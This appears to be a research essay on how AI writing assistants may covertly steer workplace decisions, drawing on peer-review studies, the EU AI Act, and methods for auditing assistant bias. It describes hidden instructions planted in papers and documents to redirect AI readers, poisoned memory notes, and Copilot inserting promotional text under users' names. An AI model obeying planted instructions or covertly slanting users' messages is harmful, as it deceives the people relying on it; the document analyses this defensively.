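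A change of criteria can favour one option even if nobody's score changes at first. Supplier B has handled only two small orders. If the assistant keeps asking about scale, the seven people may spend more time on B's main weakness and less on supplier A's late deliveries. Scale is a fair thing to ask about, so nobody would have a reason to object.

Abdulhai and colleagues argue that ICLR reviewers had good reason to be careful, partly because the conference forbids AI-generated reviews. ICLR's own statement is less strict. The conference requires reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for the result, although Emi notes that having AI write a whole review may breach its code of ethics.

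### Who uses AI, and on which papers

AI may not have caused the 0.3-point difference. Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers, but the reviewers still differ. Someone who lets AI write a review may be in a hurry, know less about the subject or be more generous than average, and might have given the same score without AI.

Comparing reviews of different papers can also make AI-assisted reviews appear to favour text written with AI. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. On average, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. Among reviews of the same paper, the differences were 0.24 and 0.34, and the gap between them was no longer statistically significant.

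Most of the apparent favouritism came from leniency towards weak papers, which were more likely to be AI-assisted. When another reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. Scores for good papers were almost the same. An assistant with the same leniency would help whichever supplier was worse, even if it had no bias towards A or B.

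*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites earlier comparisons of reviews of the same paper, in which AI-assisted reviews also scored papers higher, by about 0.14 points, and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%.

Emi thinks reviewers are handing over their judgement to AI as well as the writing. If they used AI only to phrase their own opinions, he argues, the scores would be the same with and without it. But generous reviewers may use AI more, and the scores in submitted AI-generated reviews are closer to those of human reviewers than to those that models give by themselves. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), three models gave ICLR 2026 papers average scores between 6.8 and 7.9, while human reviewers gave an average of 4.3. The AI-generated reviews that people submitted averaged 4.43.

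These reviewers may have decided on a score themselves and asked AI to write the reasons, or asked it for a harsh review. The comparison is rough because they may have used other models and instructions, but it suggests that AI influenced the reasons more than the scores. The area chair and the paper's authors read both, and the authors may change their work to suit criteria that no person chose.

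The area chairs use AI too, and Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial use in up to 49% of the chairs' written decisions for ICLR 2025. Among papers with similar scores, those with AI-assisted decisions had about 1.24 times the odds of acceptance. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it which to accept, it accepted only 19%, whereas the chairs had accepted 47%, so the chairs were evidently not just copying a model's verdict. Chairs who use AI may be more lenient anyway, or a model may help them write a convincing case for a paper they already wanted to accept.

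Several reviews of the same paper may also no longer be separate opinions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI reviewers offer less varied perspectives than human reviewers do. An area chair will usually take a point more seriously when three reviews make it, but if all three reviewers used AI, the agreement may come from the model.

### A trial that randomised permission

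Randomly deciding who may use AI removes selection bias. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, did this at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Some reviewers were not allowed to use AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

The researchers took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule and randomly assigned a tenth of them to the ban. This made almost no difference. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the looser rule, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer.

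In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned one of the two rules to each reviewer who would accept either. On 940 papers reviewed by both groups, the groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

These results would be strong evidence that AI does not push scores if everyone had followed the rules, but many reviewers broke them. The detector made by Emi's company classified 48% of the reviews by people assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those by people allowed some help. The ban may therefore have changed the behaviour of only about 13% of reviewers. If AI added 0.3 points to each of their scores, the two groups' averages would differ by only about 0.04, too little for the trial to detect.

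A survey taken after reviewing ended suggests a much larger change in behaviour. Only 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, while 91.5% of those allowed some help reported using it. On these figures, an effect of 0.3 points would raise the average by about 0.2, which the trial would easily have detected. But the survey also included people who had chosen their rule, and some who broke the ban may not have admitted it. The trial is good evidence that allowing limited help did not change ICML's decisions, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when people rely on AI heavily.

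Reviewers also enter their scores as numbers, so an area chair can see that a reviewer gave a paper 3 even if the assistant made the review sound more enthusiastic. The seven colleagues don't have this safeguard, because they have to work out one another's positions from the emails alone.

An assistant can also influence reviewers by commenting on reviews they have already written. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of all ICLR 2025 reviews to receive such comments. The assistant asked reviewers to make vague criticism more specific, pointed to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Reviewers who received feedback were more likely to revise their reviews (26.6%, compared with 9.4% of the control group) and to change their scores after the papers' authors replied.

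Everyone knew that the feedback came from AI, and the researchers wanted to improve the reviews. Scores changed more often, but that isn't evidence of a push in one direction. However, the assistant commented mostly on criticism. An office assistant that asked for evidence whenever somebody complained about A, but never when somebody praised A, could discourage complaints even while making each one more precise.

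### Text that outsiders add

In March 2026, developers found that Copilot, the assistant on Microsoft-owned GitHub, had been adding promotional text to their work. Programmers use GitHub to propose changes to shared code in "pull requests", which colleagues read before approving. According to heise online, the developer Zach Manson published a pull request in which Copilot was supposed to correct typos but had also added a tip recommending a productivity tool called Raycast, with a link.

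TechSpot (2026) reported that a search found more than 11,000 pull requests with nearly identical messages. Manson said he "wasn't even aware" that Copilot could edit other users' descriptions and comments. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reports that Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, confirmed the tips and said the company had disabled them. Microsoft blamed a "programming logic issue" and did not call the tips advertisements.

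Whatever the cause, the operator's assistant put a product recommendation into text that appeared under a user's name. A colleague could easily have taken it for the developer's own advice. Nothing suggests that the tips affected any decision. They were easy to find because their wording barely varied and many pull requests are public. If Copilot had described one product slightly more warmly than its competitors, there would have been no repeated phrase to search for. In private company email, even a repeated phrase could go unnoticed.

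Someone who is neither the user nor the operator can also add text through a document that the assistant reads. ICML did this to catch reviewers who broke the ban on using language models. Kim and colleagues describe how the conference hid machine-readable instructions in the papers, telling any language model that was given the file to include two particular phrases in its answer.

The planted phrases appeared in about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and in 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews under the looser rule, which let reviewers give papers to some models. In well over a thousand reviews in total, an assistant reproduced a planted phrase and the expert submitted the text without removing it. These figures miss reviewers who deleted the phrases or whose model ignored the instructions to include them.

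The phrases were harmless, which may be why the experts missed them. A planted opinion might attract more attention, but Sharma and colleagues cite two studies in which hidden instructions manipulated AI reviewers. A supplier could similarly hide a request for a favourable summary in a price quotation. Some assistants also store notes about their users for later conversations, so a preference planted in those notes could affect emails unrelated to the original document. In both cases, the IT department could inspect its own system prompt and find nothing wrong.

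### Complaints and dissent at work

Most evidence from ordinary workplaces concerns how people use AI and what they think of the results. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules. More than half said they had concealed their use of AI and presented its output as their own. If the seven behave similarly, they may not know which of their colleagues' emails are AI-assisted, and some may come from tools the IT department didn't configure.

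Formal complaints give some idea of how AI assistance affects disagreement. In a survey of UK HR managers by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, 60% suspected that employees had used AI in at least one grievance. Just over half said that AI-drafted grievances were harder to resolve, because the language was too formal or legalistic and lacked personal context. *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* (Gordon, 2026) reports, from a lawyer's experience, that employees' submissions used to be short and factual but are now often long, full of legal language and light on factual detail.

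These are the impressions of managers and lawyers, who can't be sure which complaints involved AI. Law firms also have a commercial interest in describing disputes as difficult. But the lack of personal context fits the comparison of student essays, in which AI editing removed many pronouns.

AI doesn't always soften disagreement. Apple's "Friendly" setting turned alarm into mild disappointment, but the employees who used AI for their complaints apparently ended up sounding more adversarial. This may be partly because of what they asked for, since someone preparing a grievance probably wants it to sound official. In the supplier thread, an email headed "formal objection to supplier A" might therefore come back harsher than its writer intended, while a worried message to a friend might come back milder. Either rewrite could lose the details of the late deliveries.

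None of the studies described in The News International's August 2026 article *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* tested whether using AI to polish a message silences anyone. The article opens with an employee who asks a chatbot to smooth the wording of a challenge to a bad decision, and it describes several separate studies, not the single one its headline suggests.

Two of the studies examine employees' awareness of AI, with conflicting findings. Changqing He and colleagues surveyed 203 service employees and found that those with greater awareness offered fewer suggestions and safety warnings. The researchers attribute this to job insecurity and lack of confidence. Qingjin Lin and Lyuqi He studied 319 hotel employees in China and found that awareness encouraged them to speak up if they had their manager's support and were eager to learn.

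Shiqi Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that employees were more willing to raise analytical concerns with an algorithmic manager than with a human one, largely because algorithms seemed less political. This did not apply to emotional concerns. An assistant could therefore draw out some objections that people would hesitate to send to their boss, but somebody would still have to pass them on accurately.

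The most relevant study in the article, by Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, had 1,100 participants. They doubted the sincerity of people who wrote messages with a medium or high level of AI assistance, even though they found the messages professional. An employee who uses AI to object to A could therefore lose credibility if colleagues find out. Readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment rarely suspected AI, so this loss of credibility may mainly affect people who disclose their use.

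### Why companies are harder to study

Neither the grievance survey nor the studies of employees speaking up measured whether an assistant pushed a company's decisions in one direction. To measure this, researchers would need the messages before and after the assistant changed them, along with the decisions that followed. Only the employer and the software vendor are likely to have such records, and neither has much reason to share them, because the messages contain confidential business and personal information and a finding of bias would embarrass both.

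ICLR is unusually open. It publishes reviews of both rejected and accepted papers, so outsiders can compare thousands of reviews without asking permission. But Sharma and colleagues could see only final scores, because the conference's website overwrites a score when the reviewer changes it. Outsiders also don't have the reviewers' unassisted drafts.

Products also change while researchers study them. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled one of their tests on a LinkedIn feature that improved users' posts. LinkedIn had offered the feature for more than two years but discontinued it shortly after they submitted their paper.

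Even a company that opened all its records would have few comparable decisions. ICLR received more than 19,000 papers for 2026, with several reviews of each, so a difference of 0.3 points stands out from ordinary disagreement among reviewers. But the seven colleagues may choose a supplier only once every few years. If they pick A, their emails could show that the assistant favoured A, but a single decision can't show whether they would have chosen B without the assistant.

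## Whether disclosure works, and what the law requires

Even if nobody can tell afterwards whether an assistant changed the choice of supplier, the company could tell the seven colleagues about the assistant beforehand. It could disclose four different things, and the table gives an example of each as it might appear under an email about supplier A.

| What the label discloses | Example |
|---|---|
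| That someone used AI | "Written with AI assistance" |
| How much the AI changed | "The assistant rewrote four of six sentences" |
| The assistant's objective and instructions | "The IT department has told the assistant to mention A's contract" |
| The direction in which it tends to push | "In tests, this assistant made emails more favourable to A" |

Most labels disclose only that someone used AI. A reader can't use that to correct for steering, because the assistant might have added praise for a proposal or removed it. Disclosing how much the assistant changed isn't much more helpful, because it can rewrite every sentence without altering the writer's position, or alter that position by deleting a single "perhaps".

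Publishing the instructions would expose a planted line about A's contract, but not a slant that came from training. Even a slant that comes from the instructions can be hard to spot by reading them. X publishes its instructions for "Explain this post", but Tsirtsis and colleagues had to run the feature to find the slant. Of the four labels, only the one about direction lets readers know which way to adjust their impression of an email.

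### Labels and persuasion

Knowing that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make people resist it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author.

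The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect differed by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) between messages with an AI label and messages without a label. Readers noticed the label, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. They judged the message about as accurate as other readers did.

The design may have hidden a small effect. The researchers called the AI an expert, which could have offset some distrust, and 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that AI was the author. Among readers who believed their label, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.8 points compared with the human label, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

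Other experiments have found a larger penalty. A survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes one in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones attributed to humans. But a lower rating doesn't always mean less influence. In another experiment in the survey, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

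The label gave readers in the study by Gallegos and colleagues little reason to reject a message, because a good argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. An email from a colleague is different, because the other six also use it as evidence of what she thinks. "A has never let us down" is better evidence of her opinion if she chose those words. A label might therefore matter more in the supplier thread than it did for anonymous policy messages.

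### The cost of admitting to AI use

Labels have a clearer effect on what people think of the sender. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that these experiments had more than 5,000 participants, that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

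Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people said they had used it only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. This held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell less among readers with a favourable view of technology. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a sense that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the work. If they are right, the penalty could shrink as AI use becomes normal in offices. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found a penalty, both for AI-assisted messages and for those written entirely by AI.

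For managers, the amount of AI help seems to matter. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports on Cardon and Coman's survey of 1,100 professionals, who read congratulatory messages and learned how much AI had contributed to each. When a supervisor had used a little AI help, 83% considered them sincere, compared with 40–52% when the supervisor had relied on it heavily. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to 69–73%.

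Congratulations are an unusually hard test because their value depends on the sender's effort. AI help should do less harm to an email about delivery dates. The survey also compared only different levels of AI help, so it doesn't show whether a little help does a manager any harm compared with none. The university's article adds that employees can often detect AI-written messages, but the survey didn't test this because the researchers told participants about the AI help.

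These findings give people a reason to hide their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann found one counterweight, which is that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the use. A writer who cares only about being trusted would therefore stay silent whenever

*chance of exposure × cost of exposure < cost of disclosure*

If being found out using AI reduces trust twice as much as disclosing it, staying silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of being found out is above one half. That chance is probably far lower, since readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment rarely suspected AI. People also care about honesty and company rules, which this calculation leaves out. Still, more than half of the employees in the large survey that Kim and colleagues cite said they had concealed their use of AI.

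Voluntary disclosure could even push the group's decision in one direction. If B's supporters admit to using the assistant and A's supporters don't, B's supporters lose credibility, although both sides had the same help. The company could prevent this by having the software label every assisted email. People would probably still trust one another a little less, but disclosure would no longer single out the honest ones. The software would miss text that someone pasted in from a private chatbot.

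### Labels with more information

A reader may take a label to be about the writer's diligence instead of the assistant's bias. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and a student in Punjab, Pakistan. They took a teacher's admission of AI use as a sign of whether the teacher had checked the result. This is a small study of schools, but its finding fits the penalty that Schilke and Reimann found. If colleagues reason in the same way, "Written with AI assistance" will make them wonder whether the writer checked the email before sending it, and they may never ask whether the assistant favours A.

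Disclosing the direction of an assistant's bias might work better for readers than it has for writers. In two sets of experiments, writers who were told about the bias were still influenced by it. They had reasons to like the assisted text, which often sounded more confident and informed than their own. A reader who prefers B has no such attachment to an email praising A. But readers could easily over-apply a general statement about direction, because some emails praising A would have been just as warm without the assistant.

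Showing the writer's own draft beside the edited version would let readers check each email separately. They could see that "A might manage" had become "A will manage". Farooq and colleagues propose something similar for teachers, with software that would show each AI output next to the textbook passage or marking criteria needed to check it.

Showing readers the original text alongside the AI's version does not always work. Someone who typed three keywords has no draft to show, and a person who asked for a summary of forty emails did so to avoid reading them. Some writers also use an assistant to remove an angry sentence before anyone sees it, and would object if the software sent the angry version too.

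The software could show the comparison only to the writer, but that may not change much. Writers in the main study by Röttger and colleagues had both versions and usually preferred the AI's. A simpler measure would be to have each of the seven add a line the assistant can't edit, such as "leaning towards A, not very sure". This would preserve the writer's position and confidence without revealing the rest of the draft.

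### Which EU rules now apply

The European Union's AI Act regulates disclosure more directly than most laws do. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them under their own authority. In the supplier example, the software vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) that employees who follow their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, so the seven have no disclosure duties under the Act. A company also becomes a provider if it modifies a system, for instance with new training data, and introduces it under its own name. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

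*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the Act's deadlines in July 2026.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated text, for new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated text, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
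| Duties for high-risk systems used to manage workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the two dates for marking, the later of which has just passed. The National Law Review confirms that the longer delay covers AI used in employment. That delay was partly due to late technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay applies to deployers as well as providers, and that enforcement of the rules already in effect depends on each country setting up its supervisory authority.

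### Facilitators, emails and summaries

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is an AI. This covers an AI facilitator that posts in the group chat. The European Commission considers a vague name such as "assistant" insufficient, and would waive the notice only where there is "almost no doubt left" that the system is an AI. The undisclosed AI members that Yan and colleagues placed in their groups would break this rule in an ordinary EU office, although the Act exempts systems built solely for research.

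The guidelines also call for an AI agent to disclose who it is acting for. A facilitator that counts as an agent might therefore have to tell the seven that it works for the IT department, but it would not have to tell them that the department wants to keep A.

Most assisted emails fall outside this duty. The Commission excludes autocomplete and "indirect or mediated" interaction, in which a person passes on what the AI wrote. If one of the seven lets an AI agent answer her emails by itself, the agent must identify itself, but if she reviews the answer and sends it herself, her colleagues need not be told that AI was involved. The provider doesn't have to notify her either, since the Commission regards an internal assistant, for example in procurement, as obvious to trained staff who know they are using AI.

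A separate part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated or altered text in a form that software can read, and to make a detection tool available. It exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the text. The Commission treats grammar correction, minor polishing, translation and transcription as exempt. Summaries, such as a recap of the supplier meeting, need a mark, and so do rewrites that change style, structure and meaning.

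This distinction depends on what the assistant did, not on what the user requested. A vendor that treats every proofreading request as exempt would leave some reversals unmarked, such as the one Abdulhai and colleagues got when they asked only for grammar corrections. To apply the exemption properly, the vendor would have to check whether each edit changed the meaning.

A company can't easily avoid the marking requirement by keeping the emails internal. The Commission allows an exception only if the output is strictly technical, reaches a limited group of professionals and is not meant to leave the organisation. The supplier emails could meet the last two conditions but could hardly count as strictly technical. The Commission does count "internal documentation processes" as technical, and a vendor might try to stretch that category to cover meeting notes.

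The six readers learn little even from a correctly marked email. The mark can be invisible, so they may learn of it only if they run the text through a detection tool. The law only requires the tool to show whether AI generated or altered the text, which is the least informative of the four kinds of disclosure. Providers don't have to keep a record of what changed.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the Act prohibits some forms of steering even when they are disclosed. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead the person or group to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely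 to cause significant harm.

This ban would be hard to apply to an assistant that makes every email more cheerful, because nobody designed it to manipulate or deceive, even if it may help A. The planted line about A's contract is a stronger case. A lawyer could reasonably call it deceptive, because the readers mistake the IT department's preference for their colleague's opinion. But mentioning a real contract may not appreciably impair anyone's judgement, and someone would still have to show that the seven would otherwise have chosen B.

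Article 5 also requires significant harm, which excludes more cases. If A turns out to be slightly more expensive than B, the company has lost some money, but probably not enough to count as significant harm. The threshold would be much easier to meet if the assistant had concealed that A's parts were dangerous and a worker was injured. Hidden steering can therefore be lawful under Article 5.

### When AI helps to manage workers

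The Act imposes stricter duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists tools for managing workers as high-risk. An assistant that helps seven people choose a supplier is not managing them. It would be if the company used it to evaluate their performance, for example by summarising their emails to help a manager decide whom to promote.

From December 2027, the employer would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. Under Article 12, the system would have to record events automatically, and under Article 26 the employer would have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. None of these rules requires the employer to disclose the direction of any slant in the summaries,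 and Article 12 doesn't specifically require the system to save both the original and edited versions of each text.

American employment rules on AI also focus on decisions about workers. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. New York City requires bias audits of automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. Neither rule covers an AI assistant that changes what colleagues appear to think about a supplier.

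### Whether hidden steering is mostly lawful

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biases like the ones they measured are "still legal" in the EU. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they tested them and to explain the models' limitations to developers who build on them. Tsirtsis and colleagues say it is unclear whether providers must test for a push in one direction. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as illegal content and large-scale disinformation, but making a post about a political topic slightly warmer is unlikely to count as one.

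They make the same point about the Act's high-risk rules for elections, which cover systems intended to influence how people vote. A button that improves a post is not intended to influence votes, even if it does. Deployers must openly label AI-generated text only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. These rules are even less likely to apply to an internal email about suppliers than to a social media post.

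They also consider the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to investigate and mitigate systemic risks and to undergo independent audits. They doubt that a court would count biased edits as such a risk. The question hardly applies to the seven colleagues, since a company's internal email isn't a public platform.

Parts of the paper's legal analysis are out of date or incomplete. It describes the AI Act as not yet in force, but the Act entered into force in August 2024 and most of its rules now apply. The paper mentions the duty to mark altered text only in a footnote and doesn't discuss the ban on manipulation, which could apply to deliberate, seriously harmful steering. Its conclusion is therefore too broad if applied to all hidden steering. It still seems right for the ordinary slants the paper measured, because a vendor can correctly mark every rewritten email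 even if they all favor the same side.

Consumer law doesn't cover this kind of steering in a workplace either. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices protects consumers from misleading claims by businesses. It could help a person whose chatbot secretly promoted a book, but the seven are buying for a company. Other laws might apply if A had bribed someone at the vendor, but not merely because a model's training had made it favor familiar suppliers.

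Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that a general duty to disclose AI-generated content might make people read it more critically, but they call for research on whether it would. The results from Gallegos and colleagues are not encouraging. A duty to disclose the direction of the steering would tell readers more, but the vendor or employer would first have to measure it. Data Protection Report notes that both must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Those measures could include training employees to expect a slant, but the seven would still need someone to test their assistant before they knew which supplier it favoured.

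## Logs and audits that could detect steering

To find out which supplier an assistant favours, someone has to compare the text it received with the text it produced. A company can do this with real emails if its software kept the right records, or with test emails if it didn't. Both are paired audits, which either compare each text before and after the assistant handled it or make the same request twice with one feature changed.

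### What a useful log contains

Suppose one of the seven writes that A "might manage" a large order and asks for a tidier version, and her colleagues receive an email saying that A will manage it. An auditor would need the items in the table to work out how "might" became "will". The last two columns compare these items with the fields Microsoft lists for the Copilot audit log in Purview, its compliance software, and with those in *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*, Google's equivalent for its own office suite.

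| Item | What it helps to establish | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | What the writer meant | Not listed | Not listed |
| Request | Whether the AI went beyond what she asked for | ID number | Label such as "proofread" |
| System prompt | Whether an instruction caused the change | Not listed | Not listed |
| Model version | Whether an update caused it | Listed | Not listed |
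| Suggestions offered | What the writer saw | ID number | Not listed |
| What she accepted | Who introduced the change | Not listed | Not listed |
| Text sent | What her colleagues read | Not listed | Not listed |

The log should include rejected suggestions, because autocomplete may influence even people who accept none of them. It should also include any drafts the system discarded before the writer saw them, since an operator can steer by choosing which of several accurate drafts the writer sees. The "original draft" is the set of messages covered when the system writes a summary, and the discussion before each post when it acts as a facilitator.

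The two products' logs mainly show who used AI and where. Microsoft's also lists the files that Copilot read and flags suspected hidden instructions in them, which could expose a supplier that planted a request in its price quotation. Google's labels show more about what the user wanted, because they distinguish "proofread" from "refine_persuasive". A company could use them to check whether A's supporters ask for persuasive rewrites more often than B's do, but it could not see what the rewrites said.

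Some of the missing text is in the user's mailbox, where Microsoft stores prompts and responses and investigators with the right permissions can search for them. The mailbox normally contains the sent email too, so an investigator could try to match it to the prompt and response. That works only if the stored prompt includes the draft, and it becomes guesswork if the writer combined several versions. Records may be less complete for agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio, which are the agents an IT department can configure most freely. Microsoft puts only a conversation ID in the audit log for these agents, and a separate tool tries to retrieve the text.

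Google keeps prompts and responses for at least 90 days, or indefinitely if administrators choose, but users can delete their conversations unless an administrator prevents it. Google keeps activity records for up to 180 days, and Microsoft keeps them for 180 days by default. A company that starts to doubt its choice of supplier a year later may therefore have lost the activity records, unless it exported them or arranged to keep them longer. The prompts and responses may still exist, depending on the company's retention settings and what users have deleted.

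Research tools come closer to a complete record. CoAuthor, which Lee, Liang and Yang published in 2022, records a writing session keystroke by keystroke, including the suggestions GPT-3 offered and whether the writer accepted them. HaLLMark, which Hoque and colleagues presented in 2024, stores a writer's exchanges with a language model and shows which parts of the finished text came from it. These tools were designed to study and document writing, so neither is a ready-made check on an operator's instructions, but they show that recording suggestions and acceptances is technically feasible.

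The software has to save the draft before rewriting it, because nobody can reliably recover it from the sent email. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested how much of a writer's style survives rewriting, using emails by 20 people at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A program that recognises writers by their style identified the author of 71% of the original emails, but only 19% after a small Qwen model had rewritten them to be clear and professional. Random guessing would give 5%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini had a similar effect. Malik and Awan add that heavily rewritten text may also evade AI detectors, so an auditor with only the sent emails might not know which ones to examine.

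### Privacy and candour

A log of drafts is more intrusive than an archive of sent emails, because it contains sentences that people decided not to send. If one of the seven uses the assistant to take the anger out of a complaint about A, she won't want her manager to read the first version. If she expects the manager to see it, she may tone it down herself or paste it into a private chatbot. The log would then lack the objections that an assistant is most likely to soften, and an audit would underestimate the steering. We don't know how many people would react like this, but one or two in a group of seven would be enough to matter.

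Removing names is weak protection. Microsoft's tool for detecting misconduct in messages replaces usernames with pseudonyms and restricts who can see what. But after Malik and Awan removed signatures and quoted text, the program they used still identified who wrote 58% of the original emails, and a simpler program identified 85%. In a team of seven, a colleague could probably identify the writer from the content alone. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the user's email address and device for each event, so an administrator can see who relies on AI and how often, even from a log without any text.

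A company can answer many questions about steering without keeping the drafts. Its software could score the stance of the draft and the sent email, save the two scores with the topic and the version of the system prompt, and delete the draft. These records would be enough to estimate the average push towards A. But nobody could rescore the emails if the scoring method turned out to be faulty, so the company could keep the full text of a small random sample for a fixed period, in a place that managers can't search.

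### Comparing each text before and after

The most direct audit is to calculate directional bias, the average change in stance score. Tsirtsis and colleagues used public posts already labelled as for or against a topic, but the company would first need people to label some old emails as favouring A or B, to give the scoring method its two reference points. It could then run equal numbers of these emails from each side through the assistant.

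Human readers can do the scoring instead. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, about ten people rated each paragraph without knowing whether AI had helped to write it. Readers can judge qualities that a stance score ignores, such as how sure the writer seems, but hiring them is expensive. Having ten people rate both texts in each of 144 pairs would take 2,880 readings, and the company could show confidential emails only to people it trusted.

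This audit can detect a consistent push whether it comes from training or from an instruction, but it needs a draft that the assistant hasn't influenced. Someone who types three keywords has no draft to compare, and autocomplete influences the draft as the person writes it, so the "before" text may already lean towards A. To measure that influence, the company would have to compare what people wrote with the assistant to what other people wrote without it.

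Summaries and recaps are also difficult to audit because many of their sentences favour neither side. Tsirtsis and colleagues tried to reuse their for-or-against classifiers on Grok's explanations of posts, but found them inadequate because so many of Grok's claims were neutral. They instead used a language model that could also label claims as neutral. A company auditing meeting recaps would need a neutral category too, and would have to check separately for omissions.

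### Swapping names and positions

A before-and-after comparison can show that emails became warmer about supplier A, but it can't distinguish a preference for A from general cheerfulness. To tell these apart, an auditor can give the assistant notes saying that A is cheaper but sometimes late and B is punctual but untested, have it draft an email, and then repeat the test with the names swapped. An assistant that responds only to the facts should favor the cheaper supplier to the same degree both times.

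If 0 means for A and 1 means for B, the two stance scores should add up to 1. Half of any difference from 1 is the effect of the names:

*name bias = (original score + swapped score − 1) ÷ 2*

With scores of 0.55 and 0.51, for example, the name bias is 0.03 in favour of B. One pair could easily give this result by chance, so the auditor would average over many sets of notes.

The test should expose an instruction to favour A by name, or a familiarity with A that the model acquired in training. It will miss a tendency to make everything more cheerful, which helps the supplier with more complaints, whichever name that supplier has. It will also miss any slant that depends on a feature the auditor didn't swap, such as the hedged wording that Van Koevering and Field studied.

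An auditor can also swap the position in the request, asking for a persuasive email in favour of A in one request and in favour of B in another, with equally strong facts for each. People who don't know the purpose of the audit then rate the emails. Their ratings can show whether the assistant writes better emails for A's supporters than for B's.

Swapping names is harder if the assistant can read the company's files, because it may look up A's real delivery record and notice that the notes contradict it. The auditor could also swap the names in copies of the files, or switch off file access, but the assistant might behave differently without its usual files.

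### Removing instructions one at a time

Once an audit has found a slant, the company will want to know whether its own instructions cause it. To find out, it can leave out one instruction at a time, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with X's guidelines. The contribution of an instruction is

*bias with all the instructions − bias with all but this one*

Four instructions require five runs, and each run has to repeat every request several times to average out the randomness in the model's answers.

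The method can fail if two instructions have the same effect. Suppose one instruction is to mention A's contract and another is to stress continuity with existing partners. Removing either may change little, because the other still steers the assistant towards A, so both look harmless. Testing every combination would solve this, but 20 instructions have more than a million combinations. A practical compromise is to remove related instructions together.

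If the slant remains when all the instructions are gone, it probably comes from training, from documents the assistant reads, or from notes it has stored about its users. The test also requires access to the complete system prompt, and an IT department may be able to see only the lines it wrote, not those the vendor added.

### Switching the assistant off at random

None of these tests shows whether the group would have chosen differently without the assistant. To find out, the company could ban its use for a random selection of decisions and compare their outcomes with those of the other decisions. This would measure the assistant's total effect, including how its suggestions influence writers and how the emails it edits influence the replies.

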